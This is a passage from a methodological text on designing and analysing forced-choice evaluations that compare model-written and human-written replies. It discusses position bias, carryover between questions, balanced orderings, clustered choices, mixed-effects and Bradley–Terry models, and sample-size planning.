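Dropping every pair in which an evaluator's choice changed with the order can exaggerate a preference. Suppose that position has no effect and that every evaluator has a 75% chance of choosing the model's reply over the human one each time she sees a pair. She will choose the model's reply both times in 56% of pairs and the human reply both times in 6%, so the model's share of the consistent pairs is 90%. That share would be the correct 75% only if preferences were stable, with three quarters of evaluators always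 choosing the model's reply and the rest always choosing the human one. Real evaluators are probably somewhere in between, so a researcher who drops the inconsistent pairs should also report the share with them included.

### Why a balanced order doesn't restore the full effect

Balancing the order stops position from favouring one source, but position still decides some of the choices. Let $q$ be the proportion of choices that position decides, and let $c$ be the model's share of the others. With balanced orders, the choices that position decides split evenly between the two sources, so the observed share is

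$$\text{observed share} = (1-q)\,c + \frac{q}{2}$$

If $q$ is 20% and $c$ is 75%, the observed share is 70%, so the distance from 50% shrinks by a fifth, from 25 points to 20. The same formula can be used to calculate $c$ from $q$ and the observed share. If position decided a fifth of the choices behind Zhao and Hawkins's 66%, the models' share of the remaining choices was 70%.

A smaller effect takes more choices to detect. By Lee's rule of thumb, a study needs about 42 choices to detect a share of 75% and 66 to detect a share of 70%. The number needed rises quickly as position decides more of the choices. In Copilot Arena, programmers would take the first suggestion 86% of the time if they accepted it automatically in 72% of cases and chose each position equally often in the rest. If they preferred one model's suggestions 75% of the time when they compared the two, that model's overall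 share would be only 57%, which would take about 540 choices to detect.

Whether 70% is too low in the earlier example depends on what the fifth of evaluators who chose by position would otherwise have done. If they had no preference, they would have split evenly anyway, and a study with no position effect would also have found 70%. If they would have formed a preference by reading both replies, the study did not record that preference. A tie option would help in the first case, and a better interface or more attentive evaluators would help in the second.

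The amount of shrinkage also depends on how position affects choices. In the table's example, evaluators choose the model's reply 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The formula assumes that position completely decides some choices and has no effect on others, which gives an underlying preference of 75%. Position might instead shift every choice slightly, by adding a constant to the log-odds of choosing the first reply. The same 80% and 60% would then imply an underlying preference of 71%, so balancing the order would have lowered the measured preference by one percentage point instead of five. We can't determine which account is right from the two totals alone. Researchers should at least record the position of each reply, so that they can estimate a position term in the analysis.

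Shrinkage can also occur when people choose both positions equally often overall. If a tenth of choices come from people who always click left and another tenth from people who always click right, each side gets half of the clicks, but a preference of 75% still appears as 70%. This is another reason why the 49.94% in the French votes is not very reassuring.

Language models can show extreme position effects. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films, with each pair shown in both orders. In the 27 sets of choices with usable records of position, the rate of choosing the first description ranged from 11% to 92%. Averaging those two extremes gives 52%, which would look like no position effect. The median share of items decided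 by position was 40%. People are unlikely to have such strong habits, and the models were fairly old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, but opposite position effects can cancel out in an average with any evaluators.

The same data show how shrinkage can create a false difference between two conditions. Position decided 72% of Llama's choices when Llama had written the product description, but only 26% when another model had. Llama therefore seemed to favor its own descriptions about 20 percentage points less. When Żatuchin removed the items that position had decided, the gap disappeared, and Llama's own descriptions came out about 2 points ahead.

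Something similar could contribute to the gap in the politeness study's goal questions, where the aligned share was 75% for model replies and 66% for human ones. If position decided more of the choices between human replies, it would pull their share closer to 50%. To explain the whole gap, position would have to decide about 36% of those choices and none of the choices between model replies, which seems unlikely because the same evaluators answered both kinds of question on the same kind of screen. A smaller imbalance could still explain part of the gap. A researcher could check for one by showing some evaluators the same pairs again in the opposite order.

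## Ordering the questions and limiting carryover

Showing evaluators the same pair twice is a fair test only if they don't remember their first answer. Questions about different pairs can also affect one another, and randomising which reply comes first doesn't prevent this. In the politeness study, each evaluator answered 20 questions, five about each scenario, so earlier questions might have influenced every answer after the first.

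### How an earlier question changes a later answer

| Type of carryover | How it might affect choices between replies to Jenny |
|---|---|
| Contrast | After a cruel reply, a merely blunt one seems gentle |
| Assimilation | After a warm reply, the next one seems warmer too |
| A rule adopted early | The evaluator decides to pick whichever reply mentions a flaw, and does so to the end |
| Familiarity | She recognises a reply from an earlier question and picks it again |
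| Learning | After a few pairs, she realises that the number of hearts matters |
| Fatigue | By the last scenario, she skims and picks whichever reply sounds nicer |

Some of these effects can cancel each other out. Contrast and assimilation work in opposite directions, and learning and fatigue may too, so finding no overall change doesn't show that earlier questions had no effect. The effects also need different remedies. A gap between questions should weaken contrast, but it won't help if the evaluator has settled on a rule and intends to keep using it.

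The evidence for some of these effects is thin. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) reports interviews with two people who had scored texts on a scale from objective to subjective. One thought that several subjective texts in a row had made them look for signs of objectivity, and so score the next text as more objective. That would be a contrast effect, but the evidence is one person's recollection. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) measured how much wording each of 73 crowdworkers reused when writing reading-comprehension questions, 1,225 in total. Heavy reuse could mean that a worker had found a formula and kept using it, or that they weren't trying.

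### Experiments with ratings and labels

Most experimental evidence on carryover comes from studies where people rated or labelled one item at a time. These studies show that carryover exists, but not how large it is in forced choices between replies.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a worker's answer depended on the one she had just given:

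$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2 G_t$$

$Y_t$ is the worker's answer to item $t$, $Y_{t-1}$ is her previous answer, and $G_t$ is a reference answer from experts or from many other workers. For questions with two possible answers, the left side is the log-odds. If workers judged each item independently, $\beta_1$ would be zero. A positive $\beta_1$ means answers tend to resemble the previous one, and a negative $\beta_1$ means they tend to differ from it.

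In the task most like a forced choice, workers read about two events and picked the one that happened first. After Mathur and colleagues excluded people who gave the same answer every time, $\beta_1$ was −0.51, which means an otherwise undecided worker would repeat her previous answer about 44% of the time rather than 50%. The effect was smaller when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, with an undecided worker repeating her previous answer about 48% of the time.

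Contrast could explain this, but so could the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one answer makes the other more likely. An evaluator who has chosen the reply on the left three times in a row may feel that the one on the right is due. If the replies are randomly assigned to sides, this habit only adds noise.

Ratings of translations showed the opposite pattern. Workers scored 100 translations each on a sliding scale, and translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that these effects average out.

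*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) used a task with known answers. Workers on Prolific saw circles one at a time and rated how large each was compared with the whole set. In one experiment, 240 workers rated five circles, and all 120 possible orders were used. Ratings of different circles were closer together when the circles appeared first than when they appeared last, as if workers were saving the extreme ratings for later.

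In another experiment, two groups of 25 workers ended by rating the same five large circles. Those who had first seen five small circles gave the large ones an average of 8.99 out of 10, while those who had already seen the large ones gave them 6.78. Most of this difference may not be error, because the workers had to rate each circle relative to the set they saw. The correct averages were therefore about 8 for the first group and 5.5 for the second.

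Wang and Pananjady's third experiment is better evidence of a mistake. Fifty workers saw the smallest circle first and the second smallest last, with three larger ones in between. At the end, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had rated the two in the wrong order because the circles in between had shifted their ratings.

### One screen or two

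Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, asked 917 people on Prolific whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000, using one of five versions of the task.

| Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
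| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Moving from one screen to two raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by about seven percentage points. Carryover could explain the increase, but so could the answer format, which also changed. On one screen, people ticked whichever labels applied and could easily tick one box and move on, while on two screens they had to answer each question separately.

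The two arrangements with separate screens for each tweet differ only in question order. Asking about hate speech second lowered its share by 1.4 points, and asking about offensive language second made almost no difference. But in an earlier study that Kern and colleagues describe, the share for hate speech was 46.6% when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Order effects can evidently vary a lot even with similar questions, so a researcher can't correct for them by subtracting a published estimate.

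Fatigue may have affected these labels as well. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed the same data and estimated that people were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. They suspect tiredness or boredom, but couldn't test this against other explanations because everyone who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same order.

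A tired person can answer "no" for every tweet, but a forced choice between two responses has no equivalent answer. Tired evaluators might instead click at random or choose by style.

### What survives in a forced choice

Forced choices should avoid some of the carryover found in ratings. If a very bad pair of replies makes the next pair seem better, it probably raises the scores of both replies in the next pair. If both scores rise equally, the increase cancels out in the Bradley–Terry model, as it did when Wang and Pananjady's workers compared two circles directly.

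A change in what the evaluator pays attention to doesn't cancel out. Suppose that she judges replies by how well they reflect the hearts, $h$, and how kind they are, $k$, and gives these qualities weights $w_h$ and $w_k$:

$$s_A - s_B = w_h(h_A - h_B) + w_k(k_A - k_B)$$

In an invented example, reply A is better on hearts by 1, and reply B is kinder by 0.8. If both weights are 1, the gap is 0.2 and she chooses A 55% of the time. If the previous question drew her attention to the hearts and raised $w_h$ to 1.5, the gap becomes 0.7 and she chooses A 67% of the time. This kind of shift seems the most likely form of carryover in the politeness study, where four of the five questions about each scenario involve a reply written for the wrong hearts or the wrong goal.

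### Random orders and balanced sequences

Zhao and Hawkins randomised the order of the five questions, so each question comes immediately before each of the others in a fifth of blocks, on average. Across their 624 blocks, that is about 125 times, though the count would usually fall between 105 and 145 by chance.

A Williams design makes these numbers equal by construction. With four questions, A to D, it needs only four sequences:

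| Sequence | Which question follows which |
|---|---|
| ABDC | B follows A, D follows B, C follows D |
| BCAD | C follows B, A follows C, D follows A |
| CDBA | D follows C, B follows D, A follows B |
| DACB | A follows D, C follows A, B follows C |

The right-hand column contains each of the 12 possible pairs once, and every question appears once in each position. The more obvious set of ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC also balances position, but B directly follows A three times and C never does. If question A makes people notice the hearts, the effect in that set falls almost entirely on B.

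Five questions need ten sequences. Arranging the questions in a circle helps show why. Each sequence in the table after the first moves every letter of the one above it one place round the circle, so all four sequences make the same jumps. The jumps in ABDC are one, two and three places. Because they all differ, no two questions appear next to each other in the same order twice.

With five questions, the jumps would have to be one, two, three and four places in some order. These add up to ten places, or two full turns of the circle, so the sequence would end on the question it started with. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* accordingly calls for two sets of sequences when the number of conditions is odd.

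MRC CBU's *Counterbalancing for immediate sequential effects* explains how to build question orders that balance these effects. For five questions, the method gives ABECD, BCADE, CDBEA, DECAB and EADBC, followed by the same five sequences backwards. Across the ten sequences, each question comes immediately after every other question exactly twice. With 624 blocks, a researcher could use each sequence 62 or 63 times.

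These ten sequences balance only the effect of the immediately preceding question. If noticing the hearts in question A also affects the answer two questions later, the researcher needs a larger design. *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, the 1949 paper that introduced the Williams designs, describes one that would need 20 sequences for five questions.

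In a study as large as Zhao and Hawkins's, random order works nearly as well as balanced sequences and is much simpler. Balanced sequences are more useful with a few dozen blocks, where chance could easily put one question before another far too often.

### Why a balanced order doesn't remove carryover

Random order and Williams designs both spread carryover across the questions but don't remove it. Suppose evaluators choose the model's reply over the human one 62% of the time when this question is the first about a scenario, and 67% of the time when it comes later. In a random order, it comes first in a fifth of blocks, so the overall share is 66%, which happens to match the real result. Collecting more choices would not bring that share down to 62%.

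The right figure depends on the purpose of the study. Someone who asks a chatbot for feedback hasn't usually just spent a minute comparing other replies to the same poem, so 62% would be the better guide to a first impression. A researcher who cares about careful judgments might prefer 67%.

If the human–model comparison is the main result, the simplest solution is to ask it first in every block. The other four questions can then follow in the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. This prevents the other questions about the same scenario from influencing the main answer, though earlier scenarios still can. The drawback is that the other four questions always come after the main one.

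A more thorough solution is to ask each evaluator only one question about each scenario. The politeness study had 13 stories, so an evaluator could answer 13 questions without seeing a story twice. Collecting the same 3,120 choices would take 240 evaluators instead of 156, and each would have to read 13 stories instead of four.

### Replies that appear more than once

If the same reply appears in several questions of a block, evaluators may pick it because they recognise it or want to be consistent. This could easily happen in the politeness study, where three of the five questions need a human reply written for the scenario on the screen and three need a model's reply written for it. Zhao and Hawkins had exactly three of each, so they could have avoided repeats.

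It is unclear whether evaluators saw the same source more than once within a block. Zhao and Hawkins write in one place that evaluators saw distinct human and model sources "in each block", which suggests no repeats. Elsewhere they write that the sources differed "across blocks", which could mean that one person and one model supplied all of the aligned replies in a block. In that case, at least one model must have supplied two blocks, since there were four blocks and only three models.

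If the aligned replies appeared three times and each misaligned reply only once, an evaluator could favour the aligned replies because they were familiar, or guess that they were the "right" answers. Either would inflate the aligned shares, which ranged from 66% to 76%.

Stories can repeat as well. Each evaluator saw four scenarios with different combinations of hearts and goal, but Zhao and Hawkins don't say whether the stories also differed. If the software picked stories at random, about 40% of evaluators would have seen one more than once, for example Jenny's poem with zero hearts and later with three. Someone who remembers the earlier version may confuse the two ratings or realise that the study is about hearts.

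### Transition pages, fillers and shorter sessions

Zhao and Hawkins put a transition page between scenarios to reduce carryover. The page takes little time and may help an evaluator put one story out of her mind before she reads the next. But it comes only after all five questions about a scenario, so it can't reduce carryover between those questions, which is probably strongest because they share a story and have similar replies. It is also unlikely to stop an evaluator from using the same rule to choose responses across scenarios or from getting tired.

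Zhao and Hawkins didn't test whether the page worked, and neither Mathur and colleagues nor Kern and colleagues tested anything like it. A researcher could easily test this by showing the page to a random half of evaluators and checking whether their answers at the start of a new scenario depended less on the previous one.

Filler items are extra questions that the researcher doesn't analyse. They separate the questions the researcher does analyse and make the purpose of the study harder to guess. Zhao and Hawkins gave fillers to the people who wrote replies, but don't report giving any to the evaluators.

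There is a weak hint that putting other questions between similar ones reduces carryover. When workers rated news headlines for several emotions, six other ratings separated each rating of an emotion, such as anger, from the next rating of the same emotion. Mathur and colleagues found no clear carryover among the more accurate workers, but they note that the dataset may have been too small to detect it.

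Fillers also make the session longer. Adding one after every question would double the politeness study from 20 questions to 40, and evaluators might forget Karen's opinion between questions about the same poem. Fillers between scenarios would be less disruptive.

Shorter sessions limit fatigue, but they can end before people have settled into the task. Among good workers in the translation study, the influence of the previous score fell by about two thirds from the first third of the session to the last. Mathur and colleagues think the workers were still learning to use the scale early on. A few practice pairs, excluded from the analysis, could give evaluators this experience without a long session. The practice pairs should vary in hearts, goal and source, or evaluators may learn an unintended rule from them.

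### Checking the results for carryover

The most direct check for carryover is to compare answers to the first question about a scenario with answers to later ones, because the first answers can't reflect other questions about the same scenario. In the politeness study, about 125 of the 624 choices between a person and a model came first in their block. Only about 31 came first in the whole session, which is too few to be much use.

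Even with 125 choices, the margin of error on the difference between first and later answers would be about nine percentage points, so a true difference of five points would usually go unnoticed. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 4,400 choices. Researchers who expect carryover should therefore design the study to prevent it, because they probably won't be able to detect it in data from a normal-sized study.

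Results by block number can show whether choices change over the session. If the aligned share falls from the first scenario to the fourth, evaluators may be getting tired, while a rise may mean they are learning what the study is about. Pooling the four questions with an aligned reply gives 624 choices per block, enough to estimate the change to within about five points.

A flat line is harder to interpret, because learning and fatigue may have cancelled each other out. Response times could help separate them. If evaluators answer much faster in the last block and the aligned share stays the same, they may have become more efficient. If they also start choosing the longer reply more often, they are probably reading less carefully.

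## Analysing the choices

The margins of error given so far are calculated as if each choice came from a different person judging a different scenario. In the politeness study, each of the 156 evaluators made four choices between a human reply and a model's, and three evaluators judged each of the 208 scenarios. Ignoring this repetition can make a result look more certain than it is.

### Testing 66% against chance

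If evaluators had no preference and chose independently, the models' share of 624 choices would usually fall within about two percentage points of 50%. The actual share was 16 points above it:

$$z = \frac{0.66 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.25/624}} \approx 8.0$$

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens in about 5% of studies where there is no real preference. Chance alone would almost never produce a $z$ of 8. The 95% interval for the share runs from about 62% to 70%.

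Zhao and Hawkins used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which allows for differences between evaluators and between items, and got a $z$ of 7.63. This regression works in log-odds, and the simple test gives about 7.85 on that scale. Rounding the share to 66% could account for the remaining gap, so allowing for these differences changed the result little.

### Why the choices aren't independent

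An evaluator who enjoys polished prose will tend to choose the model's reply in all four of her scenarios. Once we know three of her choices, we learn less from the fourth than we would from another evaluator's choice. Scenarios can have a similar effect. If people find it hard to be tactful about a zero-heart poem, all three evaluators may prefer the model's reply.

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike two choices from the same group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other two choices and 1 if they always match. With $n$ choices in groups of $m$, the number of independent choices that would give the same precision is

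$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With four choices per evaluator and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the 624 choices are equivalent to 624 / 1.3, or 480, independent choices, and $z$ falls from 8.0 to 7.0. Even if every evaluator had chosen the same source all four times, $z$ would be 4.0. Repeated choices by the same people therefore can't explain the preference.

The stories could matter more, because there were only 13 and each accounts for 48 choices. A $\rho$ of 0.1 within stories would make the 624 choices equivalent to about 110 independent ones and reduce $z$ to 3.3. The choices are also grouped by who wrote the human reply. Each person wrote four replies, so one careless writer could lose four comparisons. The published model has no separate term for writers.

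Clustering can change a conclusion when a few people make many choices each. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology students chose between short stories by different models. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, won 62.9% of 140 votes against GPT-4o. The simple test gives a $z$ of 3.0, but it doesn't account for each student casting 20 of those votes or for differences in their tastes. Across the whole study, one student chose the reasoning model's story 37% of the time and another 80%. A statistical model that allowed for differences between students and between story pairs gave an interval from 45.7% to 80.8%, which includes 50%.

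The same study shows the problem with allowing for only one kind of group. The researchers drew 10,000 new samples of story pairs from their data, keeping the same seven students, and GPT-5 stayed ahead in at least 99.9% of them. So the result didn't depend on a few unusual stories, but seven other students might have chosen differently.

The study's estimates also suggest that 0.1 is a reasonable guess for the correlation between one evaluator's choices. At that value, the 140 votes give about as much information as 48 independent votes, and adding stories could not raise that figure above 70 with only seven students.

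Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how often ordinary tests find a difference that doesn't exist. They simulated ratings of text summaries in which no system was better than any other, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference in 5% of simulations. With three people rating everything, it found a difference in about 40% of simulations. With 60 people, the rate was about 8%.

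*Who and What?* (2026) found a similar problem in a reanalysis of POPQUORN, a dataset of people's judgments of texts. Several effects were significant when the model allowed only for differences between the texts, but none were when it also allowed for differences between the people.

Correcting for correlated votes sometimes makes little difference. When Lee allowed for correlation between votes on the same prompt in Chatbot Arena, the standard errors barely changed, because visitors rarely enter the same prompt as someone else. Lee's check didn't cover repeated votes by the same visitor.

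### A model with evaluators and items

The mixed-effects model for this kind of result is short:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2), \quad v_j \sim N(0, \sigma_v^2)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that evaluator $i$ chooses the model's reply for item $j$. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the preference of a typical evaluator on a typical item. The term $u_i$ is how much more evaluator $i$ favours the models than a typical evaluator, and $v_j$ is how much more item $j$ favours them than a typical item. Software estimates $\beta_0$ and the variances of $u_i$ and $v_j$, then tests whether $\beta_0$ differs from zero, which corresponds to a 50% chance of choosing the model's reply.

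An "item" could be one of the 208 scenarios or one of the 13 stories. Stories are the safer choice if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about untested stories. A statistical model can also include both.

Converting $\beta_0$ to a percentage gives the share for a typical evaluator and item, which isn't exactly the raw share because averaging over people with different tastes pulls the raw share towards 50%. With the median values from the short-story study, $\sigma_u^2 = 0.38$ and $\sigma_v^2 = 0.28$, a raw share of 66% would correspond to about 68% for a typical evaluator and item. A report can give either figure but should say which.

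Software may also estimate a variance as exactly zero, as it did for story pairs in 6 of the short-story study's 18 models. This doesn't prove that all the pairs were alike, because 20 pairs and seven evaluators may be too few to measure the variation.

Instead of fitting this model, a researcher can calculate each evaluator's share, which is 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% after four choices, and test whether the average of the 156 shares differs from 50%. Steen and Markert recommend this kind of averaging as an alternative to mixed-effects models. It accounts for repeated choices by the same evaluator but not for repeated stories or writers.

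### Estimating the effect of position

The Bradley–Terry model needs one more term to estimate how much position affects choices:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_M - s_H + b\,x$$

As before, $s_M$ and $s_H$ are the scores of the model and the human. The variable $x$ is 1 when the model's reply comes first and −1 when it comes second, so a positive $b$ means that evaluators favour the first reply. Cai and colleagues use this form for language models that act as judges, and trace it to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) groups position with home advantage in sport, because both are features of a particular comparison rather than of either competitor.

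In an invented example, evaluators choose the model's reply in 71% of the 312 trials where it comes first and 61% of the 312 trials where it comes second.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds when first | $\log(0.71/0.29)$ | 0.895 |
| Log-odds when second | $\log(0.61/0.39)$ | 0.447 |
| Score difference, $s_M - s_H$ | Half the sum | 0.671, or a share of 66% |
| Position effect, $b$ | Half the difference | 0.224, or a share of 56% |

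Without any position effect, evaluators would choose the model's reply about 66% of the time. If the two replies were equally good, evaluators would choose the first one about 56% of the time. The 95% interval for that 56% runs from about 51% to 60%, so even 624 trials give only a rough estimate of the position effect.

Averaging 71% and 61% also gives 66%, so the position term adds little when the orders are balanced and the effect is small. It is more useful when the orders are unbalanced. If the model's reply came first in 70% of trials, its raw share would be 68%, but the estimate with the position term would still be 66%.

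The meaning of the intercept depends on how the software codes position. If the analyst uses 1 for first and 0 for second, the intercept describes trials in which the model's reply came second, and converts to 61%. Reporting 61% as the overall preference would be an error of five percentage points.

Cai and colleagues show that with three or more sources, the software can separate position from preference even if no pair ever appears in both orders. Suppose A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. Adding the three log-odds gives

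$$(s_A - s_B + b) + (s_B - s_C + b) + (s_C - s_A + b) = 3b$$

The scores cancel and leave only the position effect. This works only if each source's score is the same in every comparison, so showing both orders is safer.

Extra terms can make estimates worse when there is no bias to correct. In simulations of an unbiased judge in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a model that estimated bias terms found 79% of the best items, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry model found 86%. In a balanced human–model study, adding a single position term makes the estimates almost no worse, because the order of the replies is unrelated to who wrote them.

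A position term doesn't account for repeated choices by the same person. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) included one in *DSArena* when they analysed 2,038 votes from 779 users on reports by data-analysis agents. But they calculated their intervals by resampling individual comparisons, which treats several votes by one user as if they came from different people. Resampling users would be better. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) uses "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid when the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately right. Analysts can make these account for repeated votes by grouping the data by user.

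### Is 75% really higher than 66%?

On the goal questions, the aligned share was 25.0 points above chance for the models' replies and 15.9 points above for human replies. Zhao and Hawkins tested each share against chance and got a $z$ of 9.59 for the models and 6.89 for people. These tests show that each share differs from 50%, but not that the shares differ from each other.

Shares of 58% and 62%, from 624 independent choices each, would also both be far from chance, with $z$ values of 4.0 and 6.0, but the difference between them would have a $z$ of only 1.4. Comparing "significant" with "not significant" is just as misleading. With 400 choices each, 55% is significantly different from chance and 54% isn't, but the one-point difference between them could easily be luck.

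The right approach is to test the difference itself:

$$z = \frac{0.750 - 0.659}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.750 \times 0.250}{624} + \dfrac{0.659 \times 0.341}{624}}} \approx 3.5$$

The gap of 9.1 points has a 95% interval from about 4 to 14 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same test gives a $z$ of 2.1 for the 5.3-point gap on the rating questions. If clustering meant that the 624 choices in each group carried only as much information as 480 independent choices, $z$ would fall to 3.1 for the 9.1-point gap and to 1.9, just below the usual threshold, for the ratings gap. The evidence that evaluators distinguished the models' replies more reliably than people's is therefore fairly good for goals and weak for ratings.

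These calculations assume that the 624 choices in each group are independent, and that the two groups are independent of each other. Neither is true, because the same evaluators answered both questions about the same scenarios. The dependence between the groups may make the test too cautious, because an attentive evaluator will probably choose more aligned replies in both groups, and the effect of her attentiveness cancels out when we subtract one share from the other.

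A better test calculates each evaluator's aligned share for the models' replies minus her share for the human replies, then checks whether the average of the 156 differences is above zero. A mixed-effects model can do the same while allowing for stories:

$$\log\frac{p_{ijk}}{1-p_{ijk}} = \beta_0 + u_{0i} + v_{0j} + (\beta_1 + u_{1i} + v_{1j})\,x_k$$

Here $p_{ijk}$ is the chance that evaluator $i$ chooses the aligned reply for story $j$ in condition $k$, and $x_k$ is 1 for the models' replies and 0 for human ones. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the average gap between the models' replies and the human ones. The random slopes $u_{1i}$ and $v_{1j}$ let that gap vary across evaluators and stories.

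The earlier model for the 66% share didn't need varying slopes because its intercept, which was already allowed to vary, was the preference for the models' replies. Varying slopes matter when the result is a difference between conditions and the same evaluators or stories appear in both. Without them, the analysis treats that difference as the same for everyone and may understate the uncertainty about what new evaluators would do.

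Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, give an extreme example from their own benchmark. Three people rated how well emojis from eight models matched the emotion in 290 sentences. When the researchers assumed that the differences between models were the same for every rater, the $p$-value for those differences was below $10^{-16}$. When they allowed the differences to vary between raters, it was 0.76. The raters disagreed about which models were best, and removing one rater at a time changed the winner in two of the three cases.

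*Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020) found that letting intercepts vary between people improved its models of how they judge what sentences imply, but letting slopes vary too didn't improve them further. Slopes can also be hard to estimate with only four choices per evaluator in each condition. If the model can't be fitted, the evaluator-by-evaluator differences are a good substitute, at least for handling variation between evaluators.

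The preference for the models' replies ranged from 58% to 72% across the four goals, but picking out the largest and smallest of four shares exaggerates the gap. Zhao and Hawkins avoided this by testing all four goals together ($\chi^2(3) = 12.54$, $p = 0.006$). So the preference probably depends on the goal, though the test doesn't establish which goals differ.

### How many choices are enough

Power is the chance that a study will detect a preference of a given size if it exists. Lee's rule of thumb for 90% power comes from a more general formula:

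$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

As before, $\delta$ is the distance from 50%. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, so $n$ is about $1.96/\delta^2$. The figures in the table are slightly more exact. Its last two columns are for four choices per evaluator and a $\rho$ of 0.1.

| True share | Independent choices | Choices with clustering | Evaluators |
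|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,020 | 255 |
| 60% | 195 | 250 | 63 |
| 66% | 75 | 100 | 25 |

Zhao and Hawkins had many more choices than they needed to detect a 66% preference, but their other questions required larger samples. Detecting the 9.1-point gap between the goal results takes about 390 independent choices in each group, and detecting the 5.3-point gap between the rating results takes about 1,090. Each group had 624 choices.

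Higher statistical power requires more observations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own medical answers, calculated that detecting a 65% win rate with 90% power takes about 114 observations. About 85 would be enough for 80% power.

It seems better to base the number of choices on the smallest preference that would matter in practice than on a pilot's estimate. Lee suggests estimating the size of the preference from a pilot of 30 to 100 choices, but a pilot of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 points. In Lee's example, a pilot share of 56% implies 731 choices for 90% power, but if the true share were 53%, the study would need about 2,900. A pilot is more useful for finding confusing questions.

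Failing to detect a preference doesn't show that two sources are equally good. Claiming that they are nearly equal requires a narrow interval around 50%, and a margin of two percentage points takes about 2,400 independent choices.

Formulas for statistical power become unreliable when evaluators, stories and models all vary, so *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) uses simulation. The researcher guesses the size of the effect and how much it varies between people and between items, then repeatedly generates artificial data from those guesses and runs the planned analysis on it. The proportion of runs that give a significant result is the estimated power. The paper's simulations are for ratings, but the same procedure works for forced choices.

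### Why more evaluators aren't enough

Extra evaluators tell us more about how people judge a particular set of replies. They can't show whether the result would hold for other stories or other models. If the effects are roughly additive, the uncertainty in the share has several sources, each with its own sample size:

$$\text{variance of the share} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{evaluators}}}{n_{\text{evaluators}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{stories}}}{n_{\text{stories}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{models}}}{n_{\text{models}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{other}}}{n_{\text{choices}}}$$

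Recruiting more people shrinks the first and last terms but does not change the other two. Sadab and Sakhawat, however, needed more raters. With only three, no number of extra sentences would have made their ranking reliable, but about 27 raters would have been enough with the 290 sentences they already had.

Suppose the models' share typically varies by 15 percentage points between evaluators, 5 between stories and 6 between models. These figures are invented, but the 15 points between evaluators matches a $\rho$ of about 0.1.

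| Design | Margin of error for models in general |
|---|---|
| 3 models, 13 stories, 156 evaluators | 8.4 points |
| The same, with 312 evaluators | 7.9 points |
| The same, with unlimited evaluators | 7.3 points |
| 6 models, 13 stories, 156 evaluators | 6.9 points |

Adding three models helps more than adding any number of evaluators. Even these margins are too narrow, because three models are too few to give a good estimate of how much models vary. Researchers also usually pick well-known models, as Zhao and Hawkins did, rather than sampling at random from a larger population.

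A narrower claim is often sensible. If the result is only about those three models, the models term drops out and the margin in the first row falls to about 5 points. Results for each model would also be useful. If each model supplied a third of the replies, its own share would have a margin of at least 6 points, small enough to notice if one model was responsible for most of the preference.

Prompts raise the same issue. All 13 stories are about someone who wants an opinion on something they have made or performed, so the 66% may not apply to feedback on a business plan or a medical decision. Using similar prompts makes a preference easier to detect but narrows the conclusion. Lee found that results varied more between prompts in Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own, than in MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set, by a factor of about 1.5.

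The number of samples per model also matters. The short-story study kept only one story per model for each prompt, at a temperature of 1.0, so a model could lose a comparison because of one unlucky draft. Good and bad luck largely cancel out over many prompts, but not when the claim is about a single prompt. Adding evaluators would only give a more precise judgement of that one draft. The researcher would need several samples for that prompt, at the temperature people normally use.

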